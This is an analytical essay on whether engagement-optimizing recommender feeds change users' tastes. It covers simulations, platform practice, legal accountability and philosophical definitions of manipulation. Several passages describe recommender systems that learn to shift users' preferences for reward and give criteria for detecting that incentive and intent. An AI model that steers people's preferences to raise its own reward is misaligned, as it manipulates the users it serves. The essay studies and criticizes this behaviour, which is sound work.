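The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but users' later choices had almost no value when judged by their original tastes. The system had moved most users' tastes to one part of the circle. The myopic system moved tastes toward the same place, though less strongly, so an operator can't prevent preference shifts just by making its system myopic. With a random feed, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

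The penalized version maximized all three measures together, with equal weight, so its high scores in the last two rows are not surprising. Its engagement is more informative. It was 30% lower than that of the unpenalized long-horizon system, and also lower than the myopic system's. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

The most important limit is that Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that the incentive would show. They made users' choices less random around two points on the circle, so a system could get more engagement by moving people there. They acknowledge that real settings may not have this property. The results show that a system trained on long-run engagement can find a way to increase it by shifting preferences when one exists, but not that an app could shift Ruth's preferences from football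 to cooking or would gain anything by doing so. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

Carroll and colleagues also trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and picked, then used it to predict how tastes would change under a different system. The model ranked the long-horizon systems with and without the penalty in the right order, but it overestimated the unpenalized system's combined score on the three measures, predicting 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. If the method worked on real people, operators could use it to forecast shifts in taste before launching a ranking.

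### Whether feeds make people predictable

Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's coauthors, had already made a bolder claim about real feeds in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In the passage zdgroff quotes, Russell writes that the best way for an algorithm to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he links such algorithms to the resurgence of fascism.

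A recommender can be right more often when its users are more predictable. Suppose Ruth wants cooking on half her evenings and football on the rest, and the app can't predict which she'll want on a given evening. Whatever it picks will be right about half the time. If it changed her preferences so that she wanted cooking nine evenings out of ten, it could be right 90% of the time by always picking cooking.

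zdgroff agreed that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this but doubted that existing ones did. People are hard to change, so the gains from making them more predictable might disappear in the noise. They might also be tiny compared with the gains from showing people what they already like to click on.

Noise wouldn't necessarily stop a large platform from detecting that a change in taste brings more clicks. Even if the gain were only 0.01 clicks per user over ten rounds, a test with about 450,000 people in each group could usually detect it. The comparison with existing tastes is harder to answer. Another user in the thread, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximizes clicks shows it to them, and the content may then make them more extreme. On this account, the system can radicalize users without gaining anything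 from their becoming predictable.

Unlike the simpler explanation, Russell's doesn't fit a myopic system, one that maximizes only the next click. Such a system never shows B in the example above. Russell describes a system that maximizes the chance of a click on the items it presents, but his argument needs one that is also rewarded for later clicks.

reallyeli proposed an experiment that could separate the two explanations. It would give the system a choice between an item with a high chance of a click and another with a lower chance that polarizes the people who do click. This is the choice between A and B, and a system that picked the polarizing item would support Russell. Nobody in the thread cited an experiment of this kind.

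SamClarke, another participant, thought it didn't matter whether a system radicalizes people "intentionally", as long as changing them is a good strategy for doing well in training. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks software needs intentions to steer people. But the remedy still depends on the explanation. A shorter horizon would help if Russell is right, but would do little if reallyeli is right that extreme posts already get more immediate clicks.

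### What working systems maximize

As of its May 2026 code release, X still ranked posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, which makes it closer to the myopic kind of system. The formula includes predictions of how Ruth will react to a post but leaves out what she will care about in June. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting TechCrunch, reports that X later expanded the published code to include the model's configuration and details of its core ranking.

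Pinterest, an app on which people collect images called pins, tries to look further ahead. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) write the company's ideal goal as a discounted sum like the one above, in which each round counts as 1 if the user comes back within a set time and 0 if she doesn't. They don't maximize this sum directly, because return visits are sparse, come late, and are hard to trace to any one pin. The usual method for such goals is reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which choices lead to later rewards. Wang and colleagues say it needs a lot of data and has to choose among a huge number of items.

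The researchers looked instead for early signs that someone would come back. They studied people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving pins and exploring related ones in depth on the day between the two periods predicted this increase. Skimming many kinds of pins predicted a lower chance of it, once the researchers had adjusted for how much each person had seen.

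Pinterest's ranking now gives a pin credit for actions such as saves and downloads that follow it in the same session, with less credit for later actions. Opening a pin and leaving within a second counts against it. This scoring covers more than the next click, but a session is probably too short for most changes of taste, so there is little direct reward for shifting someone's taste over weeks.

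An operator can nevertheless lengthen a system's horizon without meaning to. Suppose one ranking predicts clicks and shows A, while another predicts comments and shows B because B starts arguments. Both predict only the next reaction. The company tries each on a million people for ten rounds and keeps the comment ranking, because it gets 6.5 clicks per person and the click ranking gets 5. Neither ranking was designed to change anyone's taste, but one of them did, and the staff may never learn this.

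Companies do run long tests. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test at Pinterest with about 12 million users in each group. A ranking designed to bring people back to pins they had saved raised the relevant clicks by 0.95% to 1.42%, and the gain was larger over seven days than on the same day. These results don't show that people's tastes changed, since they may have just found their saved pins more easily. But a company that keeps whichever ranking does best over two months will also keep one that does best by changing people's preferences.

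This makes Russell's conclusion more plausible than his argument for it. The effect is probably weak, because a company can test far fewer rankings than reinforcement learning can test strategies, and in many tests the winning ranking will be the one that better matches existing tastes. No study described here has shown that a deployed feed selected B over A because of B's expected effect on people's tastes.

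### Whether the loop narrows what people choose

If everyone's reactions train the same model, the loop could also make people more alike. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used real Amazon purchase records to simulate shoppers. With the feedback loop, each shopper's purchases became more varied, but purchases overall became concentrated on fewer products.

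The same group partly revised this finding a few months later. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) ran eight recommender algorithms on data from Amazon and the music service Last.fm. They retrained the algorithms every month for two simulated years and varied the share of users' choices that came from recommendations, from none to all. At the end, music listeners who relied more on recommendations had more varied habits. But over the two years, individual variety fell steadily at every level of reliance.

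They conclude that the loop gradually narrows what people consume. But the levels of reliance on recommendations included zero, and recommendations can't have narrowed the choices of simulated users who never took one. The users who chose for themselves drew 40% of their options from things they had consumed before and another 40% from what was popular, which may be enough to produce the narrowing.

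Their measure, the Gini coefficient, also needs care because a person can hear more artists and still score as less varied. The coefficient is 0 when a person divides her listening equally among the artists she hears, and it approaches 1 when she hears many artists but plays one of them nearly all the time. Someone who plays two artists five times each scores 0, while someone who plays four artists five, three, one and one times scores 0.35.

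The evidence that people become more alike is stronger, but the effect depends on the algorithm and on what people are choosing. On the Amazon data, three of the eight algorithms more than doubled the average overlap between users' purchases when users went from no reliance on recommendations to full reliance. On Last.fm, the largest increase was about 15%, and one algorithm slightly reduced the overlap. These simulations track what people consume, not what they value, so they can't show whether anyone's taste changed.

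Operators sometimes have a commercial reason to resist narrowing. *ConAlign* (2026) reports a test of a ranking method that corrects for biased training data, run on 10% of the traffic of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Recommendations became more diverse, and the number of daily users rose by 0.069%. On an app with 100 million daily users, that small gain would mean 69,000 more people a day.

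Users can also resist a recommender's influence, because it learns from their reactions. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) uses a mathematical model to compare a passive user with one who clicks less as her opinion drifts from its starting point. The second user's opinion drifts less in the long run, and she is better off if she cares enough about keeping it, though she eventually stops clicking. Less drastic methods may also work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* found that Twitter's published formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, so people could improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want.

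This is a point in the defender's favor, since nobody could train a television channel by pressing a button. But users will correct the drift only if they notice it and mind it. In June, Ruth likes cooking, so she has no reason to hold back her clicks.

### Ratings, sales figures and headline tests

The defender can also say that curators were learning from reactions long before feeds. A bestseller list even creates some of the sales it will count next week, because people buy books that are on it. The older loops differ from a feed's in several ways:

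| Loop | What the reaction is to | How soon the selection can change | What makes the next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper sales | A whole issue | The next day | An editor |
| Television ratings | A program | Often weeks or months | A network executive |
| Headline test | One wording of a headline | Often within hours | Software, from headlines an editor wrote |
| Ranked feed | One item shown to one person | From minutes to days | Software, with weights that staff set |

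Speed is a difference of degree. According to Luo and colleagues, the Chinese video app updates its models in batches rather than in real time. A headline test can be just as fast, and once an editor has written the candidate headlines, software can pick the winner automatically.

Giving up some viewers at first to gain many more later, as a system does when it shows B, isn't new, either. NBC kept *Seinfeld* on the air despite weak early ratings, and it became one of the most popular programs in the United States. The network had a reason to wait for the later viewers whether they acquired a new taste or merely found out about the program.

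The level of detail matters more. Suppose a program has 20% of the audience in October and 25% in March. From the ratings alone, the network can't tell whether the October viewers came to love it or left and were replaced by other people. A feed's operator can follow the same person from October to March and compare her with thousands of similar people who saw something else. Software needs records like these to learn that B produces a gain after three rounds, and ordinary ratings don't contain them. Some ratings companies followed the same households over time, but they couldn't show each household a different schedule and see what happened.

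A newspaper editor who learned that photographs of car crashes sold papers could still leave them off the front page. The people who run a feed make that kind of judgment when they set the ranking weights, for example by penalizing clickbait, and again when they decide which ranking to launch. They can block a harmful pattern if they have anticipated it or if it shows up in the figures they check. But they may not anticipate a slow change in what users care about, and it may not show up in those figures.

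The defender is right that learning from an audience is old, and that a headline test already does some of it automatically. Feeds add a way to learn, person by person, which selections change later behavior, and to act on the results before anyone has looked at them. Nobody has yet measured whether this process has changed people's tastes on a large scale. But the argument from precedent is weaker here than it was for scale or personalization, because older curators could seldom shape an audience over months without someone choosing how. An NBC executive could have explained why *Seinfeld* stayed on the air, whereas after the sleep campaign, probably no one at the video app had decided that its users should see more games and fewer books.

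## Who answers for an editor's choices and who for a feed's

If nobody at the video app decided to show its users more games and fewer books, a user who dislikes the change has nobody in particular to blame. Readers of a newspaper that dropped its book reviews could write to the editor. Many critics think the difference between feeds and older curators is that feeds lack editorial accountability, meaning the arrangements that require an identifiable curator to give reasons, meet standards, correct errors and bear consequences.

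The defender can object that older curators often escaped such arrangements and that software may be easier to hold to account than a person.

### How far older curators had to answer

Accountability has at least six parts, and curators differ on all of them:

| | Newspaper | Broadcaster | Advertiser | Teacher | Large feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable decider | An editor | The license holder | The company selling the product | The teacher, under a school board | A company, though often nobody for a particular selection |
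| Reasons | At the editor's discretion | At a license hearing | Evidence for a claim, if a regulator asks | At a meeting with parents or the board | A general account of the ranking |
| Published standards | The paper's own code | Broadcasting rules | Laws against deception | A curriculum | Content rules and, in the EU, the main ranking factors |
| Correction | Mostly voluntary | Mostly voluntary | Sometimes compulsory | A changed lesson or reading list | A removed post or a changed setting |
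| Legal liability | Libel | Libel and loss of the license | Fines and refunds | Dismissal, but seldom damages for bad teaching | Limited in the US, fines in the EU |
| Outside criticism | Rivals and readers see the same pages | Rivals and viewers see the same programs | Competitors can sue | Pupils and parents see the books | Outsiders see single posts but seldom the sequence |

A curator could lose a great deal under some of these arrangements. In 1969, a federal appeals court took away the license of WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, after years of complaints that it was hostile to Black viewers and kept supporters of civil rights off the air. In the 1970s, the Federal Trade Commission ordered the maker of Listerine to admit in its next $10 million of advertising that the mouthwash doesn't prevent colds.

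Neither case shows a system working well. People had complained about WLBT since the 1950s, but the broadcasting regulator kept renewing its license. Ordinary viewers had no right to take part in a license hearing until 1966. Listerine's maker had been telling the public since 1921 that the mouthwash helped with colds.

American newspapers had even less to fear. Since 1964, a public official who sues for libel has had to prove that the paper knew its statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In 1974, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right to reply in newspapers that attacked them. Having an identifiable owner did not make a paper fair, either. Lord Beaverbrook told a British royal commission in 1948 that he ran the *Daily Express* purely to make propaganda.

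Self-regulation could be weak too. Britain's Press Complaints Commission, which newspapers paid for, reported in 2009 that it had seen no new evidence of widespread phone hacking at the *News of the World*. It withdrew the report two years later, when the evidence had become overwhelming. Advertisers also found ways around the rules. Congress banned cigarette commercials on radio and television starting in 1971. That year, the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds began sponsoring America's main stock-car racing series, which kept its Winston brand on television.

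Teachers answer to school boards, but rarely to courts for how well they teach. In 1976, a California appeals court rejected a young man's suit against the schools that had let him graduate with a fifth-grade reading level. The judges saw no workable standard for good teaching.

So editors did not always have to explain themselves, and critics who contrast feeds with editors on that basis are mistaken. Most of the older rules also had little to do with preferences. Libel law punishes false statements, and no court would have heard a complaint that a newspaper's food column had made Ruth love cooking. Schools come closest to an exception, because communities argue openly about what pupils should come to value and can vote out a board they disagree with. Elsewhere, people could usually name the curator, and everyone could see the selection. Those advantages are modest, but they let people object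 to an influence before any law covered it.

### Whose speech a feed is

A newspaper that prints a libelous letter can lose a lawsuit over it, even though a reader wrote the letter. American websites mostly can't be held liable for what their users post. In 1995, a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, counted as the publisher of a user's post because it screened its message boards. That gave companies a reason not to screen anything. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

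Platforms now claim an editor's First Amendment rights when a state restricts their feeds, and reply that other people made the content when someone says a feed harmed her. Meta has recently made both arguments. In a challenge to a California law, it said its feeds convey a message to users about their own interests. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked a Los Angeles judge to throw out the verdict for a young woman who said she became addicted as a child, arguing that she was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms.

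These positions are legally compatible. A bookseller uses judgment in choosing her stock, but she isn't the author of every book in it, and Congress can protect publishers more than the Constitution requires. Congress also had a practical reason to do so, since no company could check every post before it appears. But together these positions let a platform choose content as freely as an editor does without being liable for it as an editor would be. Defending feeds by comparing them to newspapers therefore fails on the question of liability.

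Courts have begun to attack the combination, from opposite directions. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the mother of Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old, sued after her daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, let part of the case go ahead. Its reasoning relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had just treated compiling other people's speech as expression:

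1. A platform that compiles other people's speech is expressing itself.
2. TikTok's software compiled the videos on Nylah's feed.
3. So the recommendation was TikTok's own speech.
4. Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided.
5. So Section 230 doesn't protect the recommendation.

The first step goes beyond what *Moody* decided, because the Supreme Court left open whether its reasoning covers feeds that respond only to users' behavior. The step from the compilation to the harm is also questionable, because although TikTok may have said "here is something for you", another user made the video that showed the challenge. In 2025, the Fourth Circuit reached a different result in a case about the white supremacist who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. A victim's daughter argued that Facebook's ranking had helped radicalize him, and the court held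 that Section 230 barred her claims.

In August 2026, Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, denied that a personalized feed is expression. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had asked him to block California's SB 976. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the law bars companies from giving minors feeds built from their past behavior without a parent's consent, and limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. Davila agreed that removing content can be expressive, since a decision to bar posts about self-harm is a value judgment. But he called a personalized feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". For example, he said, a platform promotes cat videos because software predicts that the user will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good.

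YouTube's lawyer had used much the same description to argue that the company wasn't shaping anyone. Davila saw it as a reason to deny the company an editor's protection.

Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, attacked the ruling in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026). He argued that deciding to show people what they'll like is itself a judgment, one that publishers and stores make all the time. He is right about that, since a tabloid editor who runs a story only because it will sell is still an editor. Davila is right that nobody at the company formed a view about the cats, but staff made a judgment when they set the weights. Lowering a post's score for clickbait, for example, is a value judgment much like banning some kinds of post, so the line between moderating and ranking isn't as sharp as Davila's ruling requires.

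As of late 2026, a company could lose in Philadelphia because its feed is its own speech and in San Jose because its feed isn't speech, and neither question was settled. Davila refused again later in August to block the law, as Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reported. The companies appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026) describes a brief in which the dean of Berkeley's law school and other professors told that court that the First Amendment protects judgments about which messages belong together. California filed its answer in October, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). In November, Meta, Google and TikTok sued over AB 1709, a second California law on feeds for minors. EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* argues that their case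 mostly repeats arguments Davila rejected.

The Ninth Circuit has meanwhile narrowed the other protection. On August 10, it ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability and doesn't give a company immunity from being sued, as Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains. Meta therefore couldn't appeal before trial. *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits* (Mion, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 lawsuits over addictive design can go ahead against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat. The plaintiffs may not win, but a company that has to go to trial may have to hand over documents and put its executives on the witness stand. For someone who wants reasons, that could matter as much as damages. Masnick objects in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that the law's main benefit was to end bad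 cases early, before they became expensive.

Some plaintiffs don't get that far. In November, a California appeals court declined to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Meta has cited the First Amendment and Section 230 in asking the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that let a similar case proceed, MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reports.

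### What European law asks of a ranking

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates what an operator has to explain, check and offer, without settling whose speech a feed is. Under Article 27, platforms must describe the main factors in their recommender systems and any ways for users to change those factors. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. These platforms must also assess each year the risks their systems create, take reasonable measures against them, and pay for an independent audit.

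The explanations tend to be general. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* says that the software uses signals such as how a user engaged with similar posts to predict what they will find valuable, and ranks those posts higher. This is true of almost any post Ruth might see, so it doesn't tell her why she got this one. Clegg, then at Meta, conceded in a 2023 interview that because the process is invisible, "it's pretty difficult to explain to the layperson" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

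The duty to assess risks is more demanding, because it makes an operator answer for patterns that no single user can see. In November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the DSA through the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with a kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's complaint that the system counts repeated viewing of such videos as a positive sign of interest. The Commission thinks TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough about it. TikTok disputes the finding. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of the company's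 worldwide annual turnover.

An editor has no comparable duty. No European law requires a magazine to estimate each year how its diet pages affect anxious teenagers. In this respect, companies that run large feeds in the EU already have more responsibility than older curators did, at least in law.

Enforcement is slower than the annual reports suggest. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission made a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, in an investigation it had opened in April 2024. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments, and even users who recognized a scam lacked adequate tools for reporting it. A company can thus describe a problem year after year without fixing it. AiSeek's *EU Commission preliminarily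 finds TikTok in breach of DSA over feed risks* (2026) also lists two earlier preliminary findings against TikTok, from February and July 2026, about addictive design and the protection of minors.

In these findings, the Commission objects to what feeds do to people's mental health and finances, not to changes in their preferences as such. Someone who came to love cooking through a feed would have no such harm to report.

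### Whether a settings menu can replace an answer

As a different remedy, platforms increasingly let users adjust the ranking themselves. On October 13, 2026, Facebook introduced controls that let people add topics to the interests the system has inferred, remove topics from them, and say in their own words what they want more or less of. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that the controls cover both the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos, and that Facebook may ask a follow-up question when someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested". Instagram had offered a version for Reels since December 2025 and extended it to other parts of the app in June, according to the Ukrainian news report *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* (Сизов, 2026).

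Language models made this possible. Ranking systems represent posts and interests as long lists of numbers that users can't interpret. According to Instagram's explanation, which the Civic Tech Guide carries, a language model can now name what a cluster of similar posts has in common. Ruth can therefore read that the app has inferred that she likes bread and extreme dieting, and can correct it about the dieting. This is a real gain, because until recently most feeds didn't show her such inferences, so she couldn't dispute them.

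But the app may not do what she asks. Trattner (2026) points out in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?* that Meta combines such instructions with its existing signals, and that TikTok says its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely. On Threads, another Meta app, a request lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

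Suppose Ruth asks for fewer diet videos and the app takes 1 point off their scores. A diet video that scored 2.5 drops to 1.5, below the onion lesson at 1.83. The next day, a friend sends her a diet video and she watches it to the end. The app's predictions for diet videos rise, and another one scores 3.0 before the deduction and 2.0 after it. That video ranks above the onion lesson, although Ruth never withdrew her request. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, proposes that an explicit removal should last for a stated time unless the user changes it.

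Even controls that worked perfectly would solve only part of the problem. As Trattner says, they can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings. A girl in the kind of rabbit hole the Commission describes is among the people least likely to ask for something else, since she keeps watching. Ruth can adjust only her own feed, which won't bring back the onion lessons that cooks have stopped making.

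Giving users control over a feed can also shift the blame for it from the company to them. Meta's *User Control* says the company wants users to "be in charge" of the types of content they see, which could suggest that a bad feed is their own fault. But newspaper readers have always been able to skip the sports pages, and that has never excused the paper from correcting a false story about a player. Controls help users with influence they notice and dislike. The company should still answer for the rest, including influence users have come to like.

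### A ranking that anyone could rerun

The defender's best reply is that feeds could be more accountable than editors ever were. An editor can give reasons for a front page, but they may not be the real ones. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they had chosen on quality, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered.

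Software can leave better evidence than an editor can. For every selection, an operator can store the candidate posts, the predicted reactions, the weights and the final order. An auditor with those records can change one weight and rerun the ranking, which is impossible with an editor's decisions.

An auditor can estimate how many of a feed's recommendations resulted from one part of its scoring, which no inquiry into a magazine could do. Suppose a feed showed a girl forty extreme diet videos in a week. The auditor reruns the ranking with the same candidate videos and predictions, but without the points for expected viewing time, and finds that only 12 of the 40 would still have reached her. Those points seem to be responsible for the other 28.

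The figure is less certain than it looks, though, because the records contain only the girl's reactions to what she did see. If she had seen something else on Monday, she would have reacted differently, and Tuesday's predictions would have changed. A rerun is therefore reliable for one selection and increasingly a guess after that. Measuring effects over months requires live experiments, and measuring effects on taste requires asking people as well. An auditor also can't tell from a neural network's millions of numbers why it made a prediction. She can see that a share counts ten times as much as a like, but to learn why the software predicted that this girl would linger, she has to feed it slightly different histories and compare the results.

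People are getting better at solving these problems of method. The larger obstacle is that operators hold the records. X has published much of its ranking code, but without the data an outsider can't reproduce what a user's feed showed in a given week. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool journalists and researchers used to track which posts were spreading. The DSA gives approved researchers a right to request internal data from the largest platforms. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The DSA's annual audits also help, although each platform hires its own auditor.

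So the defender is right that nothing in the software makes a feed unaccountable. The main thing missing is institutions, which governments can build. But this reply doesn't help an operator that keeps its records private, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that recommender influence needs no special concern, since logs, reruns and yearly risk assessments are special arrangements. The defender could answer that every medium got its own rules, such as licenses for broadcasters and a requirement that advertisers have evidence for their claims. That is a fair use of precedent, and it supports regulating feeds.

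Keeping records also doesn't make anyone responsible for them. German press laws require newspapers to name the editor responsible for each section. A regulator could similarly require a named executive to approve a ranking's weights, keep the test results and explain both in public. The executive could explain why a minute of viewing earns a video four points and what happened in the tests when it earned two, but not why Ruth got a particular bread video on a particular night.

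## One standard for teachers, advertisers and feeds

An executive who has to defend a feed's ranking weights in public needs some idea of what counts as influencing people badly, as does a school board reviewing a reading list or a regulator reviewing a cereal advertisement. A good test has to apply to every curator, because the executive could fairly object that a standard invented only for feeds was rigged.

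Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several such tests, mostly while trying to define manipulation. Four of them give different answers about these six curators:

- A literature teacher assigns *Emma*, hoping her pupils will come to love Jane Austen, and explains what she admires in it.
- A tabloid editor leads with a frightening crime because frightening crimes sell papers.
- A cereal company uses a cartoon tiger to advertise to four-year-olds.
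- A programmer at a public radio station plays unfamiliar songs between hits, because people tend to like what they have heard before.
- A video app ranks posts by predicted engagement, and Ruth comes to love cooking.
- A music app plays Ruth unfamiliar songs because she asked it to broaden her taste.

### Influence that people can't see

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Persuasion is open, and so is coercion, since someone robbed at gunpoint knows why he is handing over his wallet. In one of their examples, a man loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of him tempt him but don't manipulate him, because he can see what they are doing. Other friends secretly agree to keep him sober by posting articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. They do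 manipulate him, even though they help him do what he thinks best.

Manipulators usually exploit people's weaknesses, and they do so more effectively when they target a particular person's weaknesses. But for influence to count as manipulation, Susser and colleagues strictly require only that it be hidden and intentional.

An influence can be open even if people don't understand the psychology behind it. Smokers know roughly why there are gruesome pictures on cigarette packs. But if it turned out that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to put them there to drive smokers to drink, the influence would have been hidden.

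By this test, the teacher does nothing wrong, since her pupils know she wants them to like the book. The tabloid editor mostly passes too, because readers know front pages are meant to sell papers. The cereal company fails, because a four-year-old doesn't know the tiger is there to sell cereal. The radio programmer is harder to judge. Listeners don't know why the new song follows a hit, but they know the station hopes they will like new music, and few would feel tricked if they found out.

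Ruth's video app is harder to judge. Most people know that an app's operator wants them to keep watching. But they misunderstand why they see particular videos if they think the ranking only follows their tastes and the operator actually chose it because it kept people watching longer. Even then, if nobody at the company foresaw that the ranking would give Ruth a taste for cooking, nobody intended to hide that effect from her, so it wouldn't count as manipulation.

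Some designs that people object to for other reasons also pass the test. Uber's app lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends. Susser and colleagues think drivers may feel pressured by this but not tricked, so they don't consider it clearly manipulative, though they say it may be wrong in some other way. By the same reasoning, autoplay, which the plaintiff's lawyers attacked in the Los Angeles addiction trial, would not be clearly manipulative either.

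### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation is often open. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She hadn't planned to have children, knows exactly why she is getting the advertisements, and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to have doubts. Klenk thinks the advertisers have manipulated her. Susser and colleagues say that people in similar cases have been moved by bad reasons but have still made their own decisions.

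Klenk adds that defining manipulation as successfully hidden influence makes it depend on how alert the victim is. On this definition, a car salesman whose flattery fails to fool a buyer hasn't manipulated him, even though he did the same thing he does to everyone else. A government that accepted this might teach buyers to spot tricks instead of restraining salesmen. Susser and colleagues partly answer this objection by proposing to judge practices by the effects a reasonable person would expect them to have, whether or not they work on everyone.

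Klenk's own test is about how the influencer chooses a method:

1. Someone wants to get another person to do, think or feel something, and picks a way of doing it.
2. In picking it, he doesn't care whether it shows the other person any good reasons she may have.

Klenk first called this carelessness, then renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), because manipulators often plan with great care. He also stopped requiring an intention. An influence need only have a function, as a website's hard-to-find cancellation page has the function of keeping subscribers, whatever its designer had in mind. YouTube's "watch next" feature therefore fails, because the system picks whatever serves its goal, whether or not the viewer has any reason to watch it. Ruth's video app fails for the same reason, whether or not anyone foresaw her love of cooking.

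A curator can fail this standard even when the content is good. Klenk borrows the example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she has worked out that they will win the election. The teacher meets the standard if she explains *Emma* so that her pupils can see what is good about it, but not if she would have been just as willing to use flattery. The tabloid editor and the cereal company both fail to meet it.

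The radio programmer seems to fail too, since she relies on familiarity. But she could reply that people can only find out whether a song is good by hearing it, so playing it reveals all the reasons there are. Klenk concedes that the idea of revealing reasons needs more work, which matters a great deal for judging influence on taste. The music app is hard to judge for the same reason. It fails if it picks the new songs Ruth is least likely to skip, but may pass if it picks songs that show what is good about an unfamiliar style. Her request for new songs doesn't change the answer.

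### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) wanted to recognize manipulation that software learns without its designers intending it. They describe four features that a definition of manipulation might use, but don't offer a finished definition. The features can also apply to people, with slight adaptation.

A system has an incentive to change people if changing them increases its reward in training. Such an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, because a system with random settings could conceivably manipulate someone by chance, and a system with the incentive might never learn how to get the extra reward.

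A system has intent, in their sense, if its behavior comes from something like planning how an influence will serve its objective. They stress that finding intent in a system doesn't excuse its designers. One way to look for intent is to change what the influence achieves and see whether the system adapts. In the earlier example of two kinds of content, a long-horizon system showed B instead of A because B shifted the user's taste. Suppose an engineer retrains it on simulated users whose tastes never change. B would then bring only 3 clicks over ten rounds, while A would bring 5. If the system switches to A, that is good evidence that it had been showing B in order to shift the user's taste.

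Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can't measure it just by asking people, because they may be wrong about how the system works, and the question may lead them to say that the system changed them.

Harm means the person would have been better off without the influence, so judging it requires a baseline for comparison. If researchers used the person's earlier state as the baseline, they would have to count it as harm when a news app told her something she didn't know. Carroll and colleagues therefore also discuss estimates of how people would have changed anyway, such as the one based on a random feed in the 2022 simulation.

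The cereal advertisement has all four marks if it gets children to eat more sugar than is good for them. The teacher has intent, and a small incentive if her pupils' results reflect well on her. The tabloid editor has both intent and incentive, and does harm if readers end up too frightened to go out. The video app has an incentive if its operator rewards it, directly or through long tests, for what Ruth watches later. Nobody outside the company can say much about the app's intent, and the harm is doubtful if Ruth is happier cooking.

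Whether a curator counts as a manipulator then depends on how many of the four marks are required. If one is enough, the literature teacher counts, but if all four are required, the video app does not count until someone proves intent.

### A limit on how far tastes may move

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a rule that ignores motives and methods. They would let a system change people's preferences, but only up to a limit. They call this bounded influence, and it compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline:

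gap(t) = distance between expected preferences at time t under the system and under the baseline

Σ gap(t) ≤ B

gap(t) ≤ δ at every time t

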